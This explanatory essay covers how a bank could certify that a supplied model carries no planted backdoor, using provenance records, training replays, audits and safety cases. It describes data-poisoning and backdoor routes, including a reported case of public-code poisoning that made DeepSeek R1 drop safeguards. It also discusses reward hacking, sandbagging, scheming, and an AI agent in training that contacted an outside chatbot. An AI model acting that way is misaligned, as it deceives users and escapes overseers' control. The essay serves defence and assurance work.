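Most buyers won't replay training or read a dataset, so they need a routine check like the ones SLSA's signed records allow for software. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before an organisation uses it or trains it further. Suppliers sign claims about the data, code, settings, software and hardware, and tie them to a hash of the exact model file. The gate checks the signatures, scans the file for unsafe code, and then allows the model, blocks it or holds it for someone to examine.

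In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when someone opens it. The gate holds the model and lists what is missing. This should catch careless suppliers and crude attacks, but they acknowledge that subtle backdoors could get through, and they have not yet published any test results. A missing signature is also weak evidence of wrongdoing while many honest suppliers don't sign their models.

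How much such a gate helps depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its job, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice in performance tests. Subversion ranges from political bias, which they also consider fairly easy to detect, to backdoors with triggers and secret loyalties that need no trigger. They expect most attackers to poison the data, either in the main training or in the later stages that shape a model's behaviour.

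They list four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. A state or terrorist group could publish poisoned text and wait for an honest developer to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne report a small-scale case from 2025 in which a security researcher put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model to drop its safeguards for users who knew how to ask. Every signature on DeepSeek's records could have been valid, because the company did train on that data.

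Insiders, however, might be able to alter the records, and so might an AI agent that helps run the training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict limits on access, audits of the data and the model, and monitoring once the model is in use. Sending hashes to an outside organisation during training would also help, since an insider couldn't change them later.

Good records can also help explain odd behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Someone may have trained it to do this, or the behaviour may have emerged without anyone intending it. It's impossible to tell which from the model's answers alone, but a complete record of its training might make it clear.

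### What nobody put in

If the bank had an exact replay of every training step, along with reviewed code, fair random numbers and data that experts had searched for poison, it could be confident that nobody had secretly altered the weights. The bank could find out what ordinary software does by reading its source code, but reading a model's training data and code doesn't reveal everything the model will learn from them.

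For example, a developer might reward a model for passing automatic tests of its code, and the model might learn to fool the tests. The training record would correctly show which tests the developer used and that nobody tampered with them. It would not show that the model had learned to fool them, because nobody chose to teach it that. Replaying the training exactly would produce a second model that could also fool the tests.

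## Combining the evidence into a case for certifying a model

The bank now has several kinds of evidence that fail in different ways. An assurance case can combine them if its top claim is narrow enough for the evidence to support.

Suppose the claim is "this model has no planted function that gives its supplier control over loan decisions". Before anyone can check it, the bank has to define "this model", "planted" and "control". A tighter version would be:

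*Nobody working for the supplier used the training data, the weights, the training code or the random numbers to plant a function in the model with this hash that lets someone who knows a secret change a loan decision.*

This leaves out leaks of customers' data, attackers unconnected with the supplier, and the software around the model, which the bank writes itself. The case then needs five sub-claims:

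1. The model that the auditors examined is the one that makes the decisions.
2. The supplier planted nothing through the training data.
3. It planted nothing through the weights or the training code.
4. It planted nothing through the random numbers.
5. It had no other way to plant anything in the model.

For the first, the bank compares the hash of its own file with the hash in each auditor's report. But things other than the weights may also affect a decision. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other parts of a language-model system that need a verified identity, including add-on weights, prompt templates and the software that runs the model. An attacker can plant something in the prompts or plugins after release without changing the weights. If the bank's model has such parts, each needs its own hash.

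An exact replay of training makes the fifth sub-claim much easier to support. If the bank runs the recorded inputs on its own machines and gets the same weights, any change the supplier made must have come through one of those inputs. The list of routes is then complete, although one of them may still contain a trick that nobody recognised. Without a replay, the bank has only a list of the attacks it could think of, and it can never be sure that list is complete.

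### Closing each route

Banerjee and Aarne expect most attackers to choose poisoned data. If the bank supplied the past applications itself, it already has a trusted copy, and the replay shows that the supplier trained on exactly those records. If the supplier used its own data, the bank can compare every recorded decision with its lending rules and have someone review the approvals that break them.

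The most serious objection is that the supplier may have started from another company's language model, trained on web text that nobody has searched for poison. Even if the supplier added nothing, it could have picked a model it knew had a backdoor. The bank can answer this by choosing the starting model itself. It could also ask for a small classifier trained from scratch, which is probably enough for a decision based on five fields.

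If the classifier uses a language model that explains its decisions, auditors can also check the explanations. Poisoning often changes a decision without changing the explanation to match, so an approval is suspicious if the reasons given don't fit the application. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) reports that such mismatches gave a strong signal on five tasks against four kinds of attack, none designed to evade the check. Attacks that disguised the explanation weakened the signal, and a second check recovered only part of it.

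For the weights and code, the bank should replay every training update instead of a sample, which would expose any change that the reviewed code did not make. A loan classifier should be small enough to make this affordable. A replay can't expose anything the supplier built into the design, so the case also needs an independent expert's review of the method. The bank can make that review easier by requiring a standard design, but it would then lose some of the expertise it is paying for.

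Audits of the finished model can't reliably expose rigged random numbers, so the evidence has to come from how the parties produced the numbers. The bank and the supplier draw them jointly after the supplier has committed to its data and code, and the replay uses those same numbers.

The supplier could still keep abandoning training runs until it got numbers it liked. But these backdoors require numbers built around a secret, and 1,000 restarts would give the supplier only about 1,000 sets to choose from. Even so, the bank should require a written reason for every restart.

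The word "planted" excludes weaknesses that arose unintentionally in training, but the supplier could exploit those too. If its engineers noticed that the classifier approves almost anyone who asks for an amount ending in 37, they could sell that fact to applicants just as they would sell a backdoor, and their training records would show no sign of tampering.

The bank therefore needs a second claim, about weaknesses of any origin. Averaging each decision over small changes to the requested amount would remove this weakness, but not those that involve larger changes or other fields. For a general-purpose model, the equivalent evidence would be a serious attempt at elicitation, or training records showing that the data left out a whole subject.

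| Route | Behavioural evidence | Structural evidence | Provenance evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned data | Finds some triggers, but few rare ones | May find traces of the planted behaviour | Identifies all the data, but someone still has to recognise the poison |
| Altered weights or code | Finds some triggers, but few rare ones | Finds crude changes, or any change if a clean copy exists | A full replay with reviewed code covers this route |
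| Altered randomness | Can't be relied on | Can't be relied on | A fair draw and a full replay cover this route |
| Unplanned abilities | Shows abilities the model has, but can't show that it lacks others | May reveal knowledge that the model's answers don't | Helps only if the data left out the subject |

Only provenance evidence reliably covers altered randomness. It is also the only evidence that would expose a well-hidden change to the weights if the bank has no clean copy for comparison. For unplanned abilities, the bank has to rely mainly on tests and inspection, however good the records are.

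### What a second audit adds

Some suppliers won't allow a replay, so the bank may have to depend on audits of the finished model. Suppose it again puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and hires two auditors who each catch 60% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. One clean audit lowers the chance to about 0.42%. How much a second clean audit lowers it further depends on whether the two auditors make the same mistakes.

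If the audits err independently, the second will miss 40% of the backdoors that the first missed. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and 16 of those pass both audits, along with about 8,935 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a model that passes both has a backdoor is then about 0.18%. If the audits always agree, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 0.42%.

Most pairs of audits will be in between. The bank can measure how much two auditors' errors overlap by giving both the same 50 models with planted backdoors. Each auditor should miss about 20. If their errors are independent, they will miss about eight of the same backdoors. If they miss 14 of the same ones, two clean audits leave about a 0.3% chance that the model has a backdoor.

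A weaker second audit may therefore be the better choice if it works differently from the first. An audit that catches only 40% of backdoors but errs independently of the first would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 0.27%. A second audit that catches 60% but always gives the same result as the first would leave the chance at 0.42%.

Some backdoors may be invisible to every audit of the finished model. Suppose these account for a quarter of the 1% chance that a model is backdoored. Audits flag models with invisible backdoors no more often than clean models, and each audit catches 60% of the other backdoored models. Of the 100 backdoored models, about 35 would pass two independent audits, and 23 of those would have invisible backdoors. The chance that a model is backdoored after passing both audits is then about 0.39%.

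Further audits would eventually find all the visible backdoors, but they would flag models with invisible backdoors at the same rate as clean models. The chance that a model which passes has a backdoor could therefore never fall below 25 in 9,925, or about 0.25%.

| Evidence | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One clean audit | 0.42% | 15.3% |
| Two that always agree | 0.42% | 15.3% |
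| Two that err independently | 0.18% | 7.1% |
| Two that err independently, with a quarter of backdoors invisible | 0.39% | 14.1% |
| Any number of audits, with a quarter of backdoors invisible | At least 0.25% | At least 9.7% |

Now suppose the supplier allows checks on the random numbers and the training run, and that these would expose nine in ten of the invisible backdoors with no false alarms. If a model with a 1% prior chance of having a backdoor passes those checks and both audits, the chance falls to about 0.16%. That is lower than any number of audits could bring it without the checks.

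All these figures assume that the bank sees every result. If the supplier hires the auditors and shows the bank only favourable reports, a backdoored model needs to pass only one audit. If it has a 40% chance of passing each audit, its chance of passing at least one is 78% with three independent auditors and 92% with five.

### Arguing about the starting figure

The 1% was an assumption, and people with different interests will argue for different figures. The supplier might argue for one in 10,000, because investigators have caught very few companies planting backdoors in models they sold. A competitor might argue for 30%, because the supplier had a motive and complete control over training. Past cases can't settle this, because they include only the backdoors that someone found. The share of invisible backdoors is even harder to estimate, because audits flag models containing them at the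 same rate as clean models.

The bank can also easily count the same evidence twice. It might choose a low starting figure because the supplier keeps good records, then lower it again when the auditors confirm that the records are good.

Auditors can avoid arguing about how likely a backdoor was before the audits by reporting only the strength of their evidence, as a ratio that readers can apply to their own estimates. A clean model is about 5.6 times as likely as a backdoored one to pass two independent audits. If a quarter of backdoors are invisible to the audits, the ratio is only 2.6, and more audits can never raise it above 4.

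The assurance theorists Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in a case can't be reduced to a single number. They want reviewers to consider how well the evidence and argument support the claim, what objections people have raised and how the case answers them, and which doubts remain. They calculate probabilities only once the argument is logically sound, and mainly for less critical systems or to weigh the remaining doubts. The bank's 0.18%, for example, would be misleading if nobody had checked that the auditors examined the right file.

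Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, also declined to give point estimates in their main findings and instead graded the evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They did so because the probabilities they needed were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreement was also over whether the tests measured the right thing, which more careful arithmetic wouldn't resolve.

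These are good reasons not to print "0.18%" on a certificate. But the bank still has to decide whether to spend its money on a third audit or on better control of the random numbers, and rough arithmetic is useful for that. With only a verbal grade such as "moderate", the bank could easily miss that more audits can't reduce the risk below a certain level.

### Inability arguments and an outside review

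AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, suggested that developers explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In one common form, the *inability argument*, developers try to show that a model can't cause some harm because it lacks a necessary ability.

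*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases and provides reusable templates for building them. The paper points out that engineers design conventional systems to a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities after training it. A safety case for an AI model therefore relies more on testing whether abilities are absent than one for an aircraft would. The paper also warns that many organisations use models that another company can update without notice, so an organisation may no longer be using the version it assured.

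Google DeepMind's case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is the inability argument that Barrett and colleagues reviewed. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

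Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They thought the tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show such stealth on the tasks it was given, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness. One reason was that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging.

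They also challenged the first step with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to cast doubt on the first step.

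The review was not entirely a fair test of the case. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of their complaints are about missing documents, such as a full risk assessment, that may exist but weren't published. They also criticized the case for departing from the method they were using, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to develop.

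Barrett and colleagues do credit Google DeepMind with a clear argument, thoughtful tests that others can use, and unusual openness about possible objections. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company. Their review was possible only because the company had published enough for outsiders to criticise.

### Critics and developers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan make the broader criticism that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to justify a finished model, which counts as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. They warn that a case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the company has already decided to do. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until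 they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and testing is only one part of the argument.

The bank's case supports this criticism. After training has finished, nobody can jointly generate the random numbers used in it, or show that the supplier committed to its data before seeing them. If the bank asks for a certificate only when the model arrives, it can't get the evidence for one of its five sub-claims.

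In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

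OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's current practice. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), summarises it. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, restricts what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does. If one of these protections fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think anyone can yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone.

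This is a sensible response to weak evidence of absence, since it can limit the damage from an undiscovered hidden behaviour. It would help the bank much less. A classifier with a backdoor does its damage through the yes-or-no answers the bank needs from it, so isolating it from the internet would make no difference.

The bank's problem also falls outside such policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks that California law calls catastrophic and European law calls systemic. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A supplier could sell fraudulent loan approvals for years without coming close to either threshold.

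Other critics want more evidence published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A better description of OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't settle that complaint, which is about whether the company kept its commitments.

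In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing safety cases should be the priority. She works at METR, which investigates the risks of AI models. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

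This objection is stronger against cases about losing control of AI in general than against the bank's case, because "the replay produced the same hash" is precise enough to check. But Cotra's point about publication applies to both. A reader who sees only an auditor's verdict can't tell if the auditor was incompetent or too friendly with the company.

### What the certificate should contain

A certificate reaches people who will never read the full case, so it has to include the limits of the claim as well as the claim itself. The bank's might contain the following:

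| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Nobody working for the supplier planted a function that lets someone with a secret change a loan decision. |
| Exclusions | Unplanned weaknesses, leaks of data, the surrounding software, and attackers unconnected with the supplier |
| Version | Hashes of the weights and of every other file that can affect a decision |
| Access | Both auditors had the weights, training data and code, and could question the supplier's engineers. |
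| Provenance checks | The bank replayed every update and got identical weights. The random numbers came from a joint draw after the supplier had committed to its data and code. |
| Audit results | Both audits found nothing. In trials, each found 30 of 50 planted backdoors and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 clean models. Both missed the same 14. |
| Remaining doubts | The expert who reviewed the design may have missed a disguised function. The bank's head of risk accepted this doubt. |
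| Expiry | After 12 months, or when anyone changes a listed file |
| Withdrawal | The events that suspend the certificate, and who decides |

The certificate should give the sample size behind the detection rate, because finding 30 out of 50 planted backdoors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%. It should also say what kinds of backdoor the testers planted and whether they designed any to evade these audits. It should list every audit anyone commissioned, including abandoned ones, so that the supplier can't hide an unfavourable result.

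The auditors' independence matters as much as their access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules for these assessments cover secure on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. A certificate could state the equivalent arrangements for its own auditors in a few lines, including who paid them.

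Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided. The statement would let a reader see whether the evaluators had understood the bank's model or had only checked that the paperwork was complete.

The evidence about a model can become outdated even if the model's file doesn't change. Researchers may discover a kind of backdoor that neither audit could have found, or develop an audit with much higher detection rates. For models that a developer keeps improving, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the case also explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, because the developer may be working to add abilities that the case assumes the model lacks.

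The bank should suspend its certificate if someone demonstrates a working trigger, a hash no longer matches, or an auditor turns out to have had an undisclosed interest in the supplier. It should do the same if a new attack breaks an assumption behind the joint random numbers.

Someone also needs the authority to act quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an AI agent in training was sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began investigating three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The bank's certificate should name the person who can take the classifier out of use, and the bank needs another way to decide on loans while it investigates.
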